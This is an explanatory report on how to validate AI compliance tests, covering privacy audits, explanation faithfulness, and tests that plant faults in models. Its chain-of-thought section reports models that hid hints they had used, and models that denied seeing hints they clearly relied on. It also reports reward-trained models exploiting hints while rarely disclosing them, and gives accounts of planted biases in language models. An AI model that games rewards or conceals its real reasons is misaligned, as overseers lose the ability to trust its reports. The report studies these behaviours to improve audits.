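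This improvement makes mistakes easier to catch. Suppose a bug raises the true epsilon from a claimed 4 to 6. An audit that recovers 44% of the true value, as Steinke and colleagues' did at an epsilon of 8, would miss the bug because its estimate of about 2.6 is below the claimed 4. Recovering 84% would raise the estimate to about 5.0, enough to reveal the bug. However, Agrawal and colleagues' method needs access to the noisy updates during training, so an outsider who can only query the finished model can't use it.

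### Inflated and misleadingly low results

An audit can also overestimate the leakage. Auditors often try many thresholds for the attack and report the highest result, which may be highest by luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues found this mistake in several earlier audits (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, 2026). Without a correction, the reported lower limits exceeded the proven upper limits up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave results 5% to 93% lower.

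Steinke and colleagues acknowledged that they reported the best of several settings. This bias went unnoticed because most audits' estimates fell far below the proven limit. As estimates get closer to the limit, the bias is more likely to make an audit wrongly report a violation. Auditors can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on separate models, as Tramèr and colleagues did, or by correcting for the number of thresholds they try.

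A low result is even easier to misread. Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with a simple method whose true epsilon they could calculate to be exactly 4.38. With 100,000 test records, their audit could give a lower limit of at most about 2.7. The whole gap came from the limitations of the audit, but someone who saw only the audit might conclude that the method was more private than its proof implied.

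Modi and colleagues produced an even larger gap. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores records during training and removes the most unusual ones. The proven epsilon stayed the same and accuracy barely changed, but a range of audits using planted images gave results near zero. They accept two possible explanations, that the filter improves privacy or that current audits miss some privacy leakage. Planted images are often mislabelled or otherwise strange, so the filter may remove the records the audits rely on. A regulator who accepted low audit results as proof of privacy would give companies a reason to use such filters, whether or not the filters protected the remaining records.

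### Machine-checked proofs

If a test can't confirm the guarantee, researchers can check the proof and the code instead. De Medeiros and colleagues used SampCert to do this for part of the problem. SampCert is a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The most important programs in SampCert generate the random noise. Computers usually store fractions with limited precision, so some noisy results may be possible with one true answer but not with another. A single published number can then reveal the answer the noise was supposed to hide. SampCert avoids this problem by using exact whole-number arithmetic. De Medeiros and colleagues proved that the programs produce noise with exactly the right probabilities, and Amazon Web Services uses them in its differential privacy products.

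The proof leaves out much of the surrounding system. Amazon did not deploy SampCert's verified code for answering database queries, because its own query code was part of a highly optimised database. SampCert also relies on the operating system for random bytes, and on a small amount of unverified code to run the programs outside Lean. One version needs 57 lines of C++ that people have to check themselves. The proof covers which numbers the programs produce but not how long they take, and an attacker may learn something about the noise from the timing.

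Bugs can therefore remain in a product with a verified core. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that audits based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on software that chains many components. It proposes "gray-box" audits, which developers could use like a debugger while writing code. Proofs and audits work best together, because an audit can reveal that the running software doesn't match the proof's assumptions.

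### One sequence or one person?

A guarantee also depends on its unit, meaning what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, for example, is a language model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state in the technical report *VaultGemma* that Google trained the whole model with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person.

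Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that, as a result, the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They say protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

If a person's phone number appears in five training sequences, the general rule for groups of records gives a limit of 5 × 2 = 10 for all five together, with a larger delta. The highest possible share of correct guesses about whether the sequences were in the data rises from 88% for one sequence to over 99.99% for all five. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

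Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages, using the usual extraction test with 50-token openings and continuations, and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested it on about 15,000 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy.

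The two results are compatible with each other and with the guarantee. Google probably sampled mostly passages that appeared once, which the guarantee protects best, while Diwan and colleagues looked for the passages it protects least. They also asked the model for contact details 200 times and got real people's information twice, but without the training data they couldn't tell whether the model had memorised it.

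### Judging a claim

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vendor that says its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because any epsilon above zero allows some leakage. The guidelines arrange the points to check in a "differential privacy pyramid". Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, and they depend on the layers below, which include correct software and secure data.

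The claim "Our model has an epsilon of 2" is therefore incomplete. A buyer also needs to know the delta, the unit and which stages of training the guarantee covers. If a company uses differential privacy only when it adapts an existing model to customer records, the model may still reveal personal data from its original training. The buyer should also ask about repeated releases, because their epsilons add up. If a company trains a new model on the same records every month with an epsilon of 2, simple addition gives an upper limit of 24 for the total epsilon after a year.

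A correct guarantee with a small epsilon is not enough to show that a system complies with privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model does not set an acceptable epsilon. A developer could offer the guarantee as strong evidence, but would still have to explain why its epsilon is low enough and how the unit it protects relates to a person. The guarantee also doesn't cover documents that a chatbot looks up after training, and it can't make up for collecting the training data unlawfully.

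Differential privacy also allows a model to learn general patterns, which can reveal information about people whose records were not in the training data. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain combination of purchases usually means pregnancy, a shop could use it to infer that a particular customer is pregnant. The inference may be just as intrusive as if the customer's own record had been used, and may also be unlawful.

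## Can explainability be tested automatically?

Developers can prove that a system meets the exact definition of differential privacy, and auditors can try to show that it doesn't. Explainability has no equivalent definition, because people want several different things from an explanation. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant and tells her that low income was the main reason. She or a regulator could check four properties of that explanation.

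| Property | In this case | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The notice gives a reason | Search the notice for one |
| Faithfulness | The model relied heavily on her income | Change the income, rerun the model and compare the scores |
| Stability | She would get the same reason if the explanation software ran again | Repeat the run and compare the reasons |
| Usefulness | She can spot a mistake or work out how to qualify | Score the answers of people who have read the explanation |

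A presence check covers only the first row. A lender that wrote "low income" on every notice would pass this check and have perfectly stable explanations, even if its model ignored income.

The explainability tests in the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit produce explanations but don't test them, so a developer who runs the tests still doesn't know whether the reasons it sends to customers are faithful.

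### How an attribution works

Many explanation tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. In credit scoring, the players are the model's inputs, and the total is the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score. If a typical approved customer scores 700, and an applicant with missed payments and a short credit history scores 600, Shapley values divide the 100-point difference among the inputs, including those two.

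| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The approved customer's values | 700 |
| The applicant's missed payments, the customer's credit history | 660 |
| The applicant's credit history, the customer's payment record | 680 |
| The applicant's values for both | 600 |

The method switches the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. Switching the missed payments first lowers the score by 40 points, and switching the short history next lowers it by another 60. In the reverse order, the history lowers the score by 20 points and the missed payments by another 80. Each input's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders, which is 60 points for the missed payments and 40 for the history.

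The two values add up to the 100-point difference. A program can easily check that sum, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to produce the correct sum pass trivially.

The values are also easy to misread. The table shows that the model would give the applicant 680 without the missed payments, but she could take the value of 60 to mean that she would score 660. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 670, she could wrongly conclude that a clean payment record would not be enough.

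### The deletion test

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how far the model's score falls. Suppose a model calculates its score as 3a + b and ignores a third input, c. If all three inputs are 1, the score is 4. Deleting an input sets it to 0, so the score falls by 3 without a, by 1 without b, and not at all without c.

| Input named in the explanation | Score after deleting it | Score after deleting everything else |
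|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 1 |
| c | 4 | 0 |

Deleting a causes the largest fall in the score, so an explanation that names a does best. Deleting c changes nothing, so the test correctly rejects an explanation that names c. Researchers call the size of the fall comprehensiveness. The last column shows the reverse test, sufficiency, which measures how well the named input alone supports the score and also ranks a first.

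Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can disagree about which input matters more when inputs interact. Suppose the score is b + 2ac, each input is 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Deleting a lowers the score by 2 and deleting b lowers it by 1, so a seems more important under comprehensiveness. But keeping only a gives a score of 0 and keeping only b gives 1, so b seems more important under sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures and a third common one, which checks how accurately an attribution predicts changes in the score, can all contradict one another in this way.

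The result also depends on what replaces a deleted input. Suppose the model is 3a + b again, and an applicant has a = 2 and b = 4, which gives a score of 10. If zeros replace the deleted values, removing a lowers the score by 6 points and removing b lowers it by 4. If averages replace them, and the average applicant has a = 2 and b = 1, removing a doesn't change the score and removing b lowers it by 3. Most of the applicant's score comes from a, but only b sets this applicant apart from the average. US credit rules similarly let lenders choose which group to compare a rejected applicant with.

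Some replacements also create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model was not trained on such records, so its scores for them may not reflect how it scores real applicants.

The test can also underrate duplicated inputs. Suppose a lender records income twice, as a₁ and a₂, and its model uses the higher figure, so the score is 3 × max(a₁, a₂) + b. If every input is 1, deleting either copy of income leaves the score at 4, while deleting b lowers it to 3. The test would rank b first, although deleting both copies of income would lower the score by 3. The lender can fix this by treating the copies as one factor. Inputs that are only partly related, such as income and rent, are harder to group.

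Duplicates can also make it impossible for an explanation to be both faithful and stable. If the lender trains its model twice, it might get 3a₁ + b the first time and 3a₂ + b the second. Both models give every real applicant the same score, but a faithful explanation has to rank a different copy higher for each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. In this example, the lender could avoid the contradiction by leaving the two copies unranked.

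### Testing stability

The simplest stability test runs the explanation software several times on the same applicant. Programs that estimate Shapley values often give slightly different results each time, because they sample combinations of inputs instead of trying them all. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing significantly. For a dataset with seven inputs, they could try all 128 combinations and get exact values. The German Credit dataset has 20 inputs and more than a million combinations, so they used 3,000 samples.

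A lender could run the software ten times for each rejected applicant and flag every case where the main reason changes. This would catch notices whose reasons depend on random variation, but it would not show that the stable reasons are faithful to the model.

A rule for similar applicants is harder to set. If a model treats incomes below €2,000 very differently from those above, applicants who earn €1,990 and €2,010 may need different explanations. A test that required the same reason for both would penalise the lender for describing its model accurately.

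### Does the explanation depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the basic requirement that an explanation should change when the model does. It examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output.

In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those from the properly trained network.

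Two methods passed: plain gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

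Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge how much they had changed. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of a model's layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps produced by a method called Integrated Gradients. But the signs of the pixel values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the model's answer, soon had no relation to the original ones.

A developer can easily automate these checks, and a failure is a good reason to investigate. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. A failure may also depend on the images used. In a picture of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight the object, so the maps look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct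 label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version.

### Different tools, different reasons

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools give conflicting explanations.

The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If each lists five inputs and three appear in both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts an input only if it has the same position in both lists.

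Agreement varied widely:

- On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the 11 most important words.
- On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some people.
- On photographs divided into large segments, LIME and a Shapley method had a rank correlation of 0.90. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered inputs.
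- On individual pixels in the same photographs, Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001.

Two tools can disagree without either being wrong, since one may measure how the score responds to a tiny change while the other compares the applicant with a distant reference. But a provider with six tools available can pick whichever gives the most convenient reasons. An auditor should therefore check that the provider chose its tool, settings and reference values before seeing the explanations.

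Practitioners had no agreed way to settle such conflicts. In a separate survey, 14 people said they had encountered them in their own work. Of these, seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no answer. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups and report them as 86%, which implies more precision than 12 of 14 people can support.

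### Inferring behaviour from an attribution

People often use attributions to predict how changing an input would affect a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be no better than guessing for methods with two properties, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and if the inputs don't interact, each input's attribution must depend only on its own effect.

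Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, and gives 600 both to an applicant who earns €30,000 and to the reference customer, who earns €50,000. The attribution for income must be zero, because the two scores are equal. One such model might give 600 at every income. Another might give 650 to someone who earns €31,000, so a small raise would get the applicant a loan. Because the attribution is zero for both models, it can't be used to tell whether a raise would help.

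Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any model flexible enough to combine simple straight-line pieces, which includes most neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. In the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

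A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution adds nothing. The theorem does not apply to simple linear models, and it does not mean that software miscalculates Shapley values. Attribution might also work better on real networks than in the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

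Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The check would raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of sensitive models, provided the output can't change too steeply.

### What can an outsider check?

A provider that controls both the model and the explanation software can make explanations look acceptable while the model bases its decisions on other factors. An outside auditor who can't run the model has to look for contradictions between its explanations and its decisions.

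Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data an auditor needs to check explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for similar people. For example, a lender might explain that it refuses applicants who earn under €1,500 a month and have been in their job for less than a year. An auditor can check whether the lender also refused other applicants who fit this description.

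The difficulty of auditing a rule depends on the share of people it covers. If it covers one applicant in 100, a file of 5,000 decisions contains about 50 useful cases, but if it covers one in 100,000, the file will probably contain none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to this share.

The share of cases an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one artificial example with 20 inputs, any simple linear explanation that covers at least one case in a billion must be wrong for at least one in six of the cases it covers.

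Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still expect outside audits to work for rules with broad coverage on tables with few inputs. Their framework leaves out Shapley values, which do not state which other people an explanation should apply to and so give an auditor no rule to check against other decisions. They conclude that a regulator or auditor needs more access to the model. Even if the rules match the decisions, they may mislead people in other ways.

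### Testing for a specific task

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should not expect one correct measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can make several different claims. If "low income" is the reason given for refusing a loan, it might mean that the lender would have approved the applicant with a higher income, that low income was enough for a refusal by itself, or that income accounted for the largest part of the gap in scores. A tester has to decide which claim to check, which values to compare and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can help justify those decisions.

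US credit notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to tell applicants where they fell short. The official commentary requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. A test for such notices should therefore check for missing reasons as well as false ones.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for writing these notices. The method groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. Credit law and the purposes of the notice support some of these choices but leave others unresolved.

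FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford have tested tools that explain credit decisions, and some of the tools were useful. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers what people can infer from an attribution when they know little about the model. A lender that tests a tool on its own model, for one type of notice, has much more information.

Suppose a lender groups its model's inputs into ten factors, and each rejection notice names two as reasons. For each rejected applicant, a program can replace each of the 45 possible pairs in turn with a typical approved customer's values and rerun the model. If replacing the named pair raises the score most for 970 of 1,000 applicants, the lender has good evidence that its notices usually identify the most influential pair. This evidence applies only to this reference customer and this definition of influence. The lender would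 still have to investigate the other 30 notices, because each applicant has a right to accurate reasons.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. A company might store this chain of thought as the explanation for the model's decision. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned the candidate's race or gender, even when changing them reversed its decision.

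Researchers often plant hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. For example, a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor favours C, and the model switches to C. The hint probably caused the change, so the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. Turpin's team found that suggested answers and similar cues influenced models that never mentioned them.

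Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

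Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models changed their answer to match the hint in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One was a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other judge models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
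|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of grader could easily determine whether a model passes. With a threshold of 90%, Qwen3.5-27B would pass under the keyword method, at 98.9%, but fail under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. One reason is that the keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, while the judge models had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it.

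Claude Sonnet 4's results for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that clearer hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the increase, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

Models also acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers, so a customer who saw only the answers would never learn about the hint. A company should therefore test the text that it shows people.

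The test remains useful for newer models because recent Claude models still follow some wrong hints, though less often than the models Chen and colleagues tested. Many commercial models now show only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the result is harder to interpret, because the full reasoning may have mentioned it.

It is also debatable whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not. A hint might lead a model to look more closely at the suggested answer and find a good argument for it. That argument could then be a real cause of the model's answer, even though the explanation would be incomplete. It is harder to defend an explanation that denies the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints but clearly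 used them.

A model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other influences on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore uses ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is a contradiction between answers. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the question swaps the rivers, and give a different kind of argument each time. Models trained to reason did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful. A company can test decisions the same way by reversing the order of two job candidates and checking whether the model's reasons for preferring one still hold.

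### What can people do with an explanation?

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. A notice might accurately report that "revolving utilisation" added 0.43 to the log-odds of default. Few applicants would know that this refers to how much of their credit limit they use, or that paying off a card might help.

People are also poor judges of faithfulness. In Krishna and colleagues' survey, participants compared two explanations of the same prediction and chose which one to rely on. In about a third of their answers, they chose the one that better matched their intuition. This tendency could hide a model's bias, because an accurate explanation of its strange behaviour might seem less believable than a false but sensible one.

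Experts have similar difficulties. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood common explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people can become worse at spotting a model's mistakes when the model is supposed to be easy to interpret. A company that relies on staff to catch errors could therefore make its system less safe by adding explanations.

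A tester has to give people a task to find out whether an explanation helps them. Suppose a lender recruits 400 volunteers and shows each a rejected application. Half also see the reasons given in the rejection notice. Everyone then chooses which of four changes would have led to approval, and a program checks their answers by rerunning the model. If 65% of those who saw the reasons are right, compared with 40% of the others, the reasons helped. If both groups score 40%, the reasons didn't help with this task, even if they were faithful to the model.

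An explanation that helps people with one task might not help them with another. A notice that names a missed payment could help an applicant realise that the lender has confused her with someone else, but it might not tell her how to qualify if the record is correct. The lender would need to test both uses with people, because a faithfulness score doesn't measure either.

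## How is a test itself validated?

Any compliance test can be wrong, so it needs to be checked too. Testers can partly do this by running it on systems they already know to be compliant or non-compliant, much as a laboratory checks a new medical test. The results show the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of compliant cases it leaves unflagged. Other experiments check whether the test gives the same result when repeated and whether it measures what its name suggests.

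### Planting a violation of known size

Suppose a lender's model treats men and women equally, and the lender wants to validate a test for bias against women. The lender makes a copy of the model that refuses some of the women the original would approve. It then runs the test on 50 samples of applicants with the biased copy and on 50 more with the original. The runs on the original are needed because a test that flagged everything would score perfectly on the biased copy alone. If the test flags the biased copy 40 times and the original three times, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 94%.

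Sensitivity depends on the size of the planted fault. The table shows how often a standard significance test flags a difference in approval rates between 200 men and 200 women when the true rate for men is 50%.

| True approval rate for women | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 5% |
| 45% | 17% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 30% | 98% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 98% for this test, although it misses a five-point gap about five times in six.

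*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an audit procedure that looks for signs of bias in a language model's internal signals. The auditor first decides on the smallest bias worth finding and calculates how much text is needed to detect it. If the auditor has less text than that, the procedure reports "underpowered" instead of a pass.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, software engineers systematically plant faults in a program to see whether their tests detect them. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. A test that detects the fault "kills" the mutant, and the surviving mutants show which faults the tests miss. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls this the premier method of evaluating test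 suites in both industry and research.

A compliance tester can do the same with a system's decisions. Suppose a lender approves half of the men and half of the women who apply, and the tester creates four mutants.

| Mutant | Impact ratio, limit 0.80 | Paired test of stated sex, average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the stated sex to refuse 30% of the women it would have approved | Killed (0.70) | Killed |
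| Uses the stated sex to refuse 10% of the women it would have approved | Survives (0.90) | Killed |
| Refuses people with a career gap, which removes 30% of approved women and no men | Killed (0.70) | Survives |
| Approves half of the women at random | Survives (1.00) | Survives |

Each test catches two of the four mutants, and together they catch three. They miss the fourth because it changes which women get loans but not how many. To catch it, the lender would have to compare its decisions with which applicants could repay.

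A high share of killed mutants can mislead if the faults are too obvious. Almost any bias test would detect a mutant that refuses every woman, so a hundred such mutants would add nothing to the evidence.

### Planted biases in language models

Researchers deliberately train faults into language models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical exam questions with one of three biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They also trained the copies to give the original correct answer when a question lacked the relevant patient detail, so that the bias would appear only when that detail was present.

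Another language model then audited 163 copies that had learned their bias well enough. For each copy, it read ten answers affected by the bias, asked questions for up to 15 turns and described the bias it suspected. A judge model scored each description from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. It did much better with copies that mentioned the bias in their own reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Giving the auditor a tool that steers a model's internal signals towards honesty lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 points. All 163 copies were biased, so the trial could not measure how often the auditor would report bias in an unbiased model.

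*Distill to Detect* (2026) tested its method on a small model that had been given a hidden preference for owls and then trained further on mathematics. An automated auditor using the method still found the preference in 28 of 30 audits, or 93%. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, and all 30 audits concerned the same preference, so other biases might be much harder to find.

The paper also warns against flagging a model whenever one of several audits reports a bias, because repeated audits make a false alarm more likely. Instead, it counts how many independent audits find the same preference.

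### Planted explanations

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. The researchers planted a hidden rule in each model that used between one and four of the facts. Some models also learned to state their real rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to confidently cite facts that played no part in their decisions.

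In one experiment, an automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted 90 others. When the models' stated reasons were accurate, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any tool that examined the models' internal signals. When the stated reasons were missing or false, gradient-based attributions improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Several other tools of this kind gave no reliable benefit. A tool tested only on models that explain their decisions accurately could therefore seem useful just because the explanations had already revealed the answer.

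Explanation tools can also fail on sound models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted signals, such as a blurred background. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a signal the user didn't already know about, and feature attributions sometimes suggested that a model trained without a planted signal relied on one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may still help, and evaluates them by comparing models trained with and without the signal.

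Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the training had damaged other abilities. The models' chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. After the researchers retrained the models with the same rules by a gentler method, one internal tool improved most on the models that had recovered most, so a detection rate partly reflects how the fault was planted.

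### Does the test give the same answer twice?

A test is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. For language models, IMDA recommends repeating runs and also testing with different wordings and spelling mistakes.

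Repeating identical prompts is the easiest check, but it shows nothing about whether other questions would give the same result. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, measured this by splitting each test's questions into two halves. They rebuilt ten published or custom bias tests and ran them on ten leading models, mainly to look for gender stereotypes about occupations. If a test is reliable, a model that looks unusually biased on one half of the questions should also look unusually biased on the other. A standard correction adjusts for the fact that each half is shorter than the whole test:

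reliability of the whole test = 2 × correlation between halves ÷ (1 + correlation between halves)

A value of 1 means that the halves agree perfectly. The two best tests reached 0.57 and 0.56, and several were near zero or below it. A related formula estimates how many times longer a test would have to be to reach a target:

length needed = target × (1 − reliability) ÷ [reliability × (1 − target)]

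One test asks models to describe imaginary people. It had 40 items and a reliability of 0.39, so it would need about 248 items to reach 0.8. Another test, with 32 items and a reliability of 0.11, would need about 1,000. These estimates are rough because reliability is very uncertain when measured with so few items.

A test can detect bias without reliably ranking models. Eight of the ten tests found gender bias across the models as a whole, but they couldn't reliably show which models were more biased. One reason is that the models were very similar. After Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, the reliability of the description test rose from 0.39 to 0.71.

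A test's wording can also change its result. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for hidden biases, where a detail changes a model's decision but rarely appears in its stated reasons. Its hiring tests signalled gender in six ways, including pronouns, first names and added words such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six versions showed a hidden preference for women of about three to five percentage points. The program discarded the other two because Claude had cited gender in its reasoning. Someone who ran only one of those two would have concluded that Claude's reasoning disclosed the bias.

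Arcuschin and colleagues validated their program partly by checking that it rediscovered biases people had already found. This is weaker evidence than finding a planted bias, because nobody knows the true size of a natural one. The hiring trial also used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks's earlier study, so it doesn't show that the program would find the bias in new data.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

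A reliable test gives consistent results but can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts, which they illustrate with tools that score teachers, patients and criminal defendants.

| Part | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 in a year |
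| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher praised by the principal, colleagues and parents gets a low score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it accidentally measure something else? | Predicted health costs partly reflect access to care |
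| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what is already known about the subject? | Income as a measure of social status makes wealthy students look poor, so their good health seems puzzling |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers who depend on the scores teach to the test |

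"Measurement and Fairness" treats validity as a matter of degree, supported by argument and evidence, so no program can establish it just by checking off the paper's seven types of validity. Agreement between measures can also be falsely reassuring. Two tools that both use arrests to predict crime will tend to agree because they share the same fault.

Fairness tests are especially hard to validate because people disagree about what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute over COMPAS was about values, although both sides framed it in terms of statistics. A test's author therefore has to state which meaning of fairness the test is supposed to measure before anyone can judge whether it succeeds.

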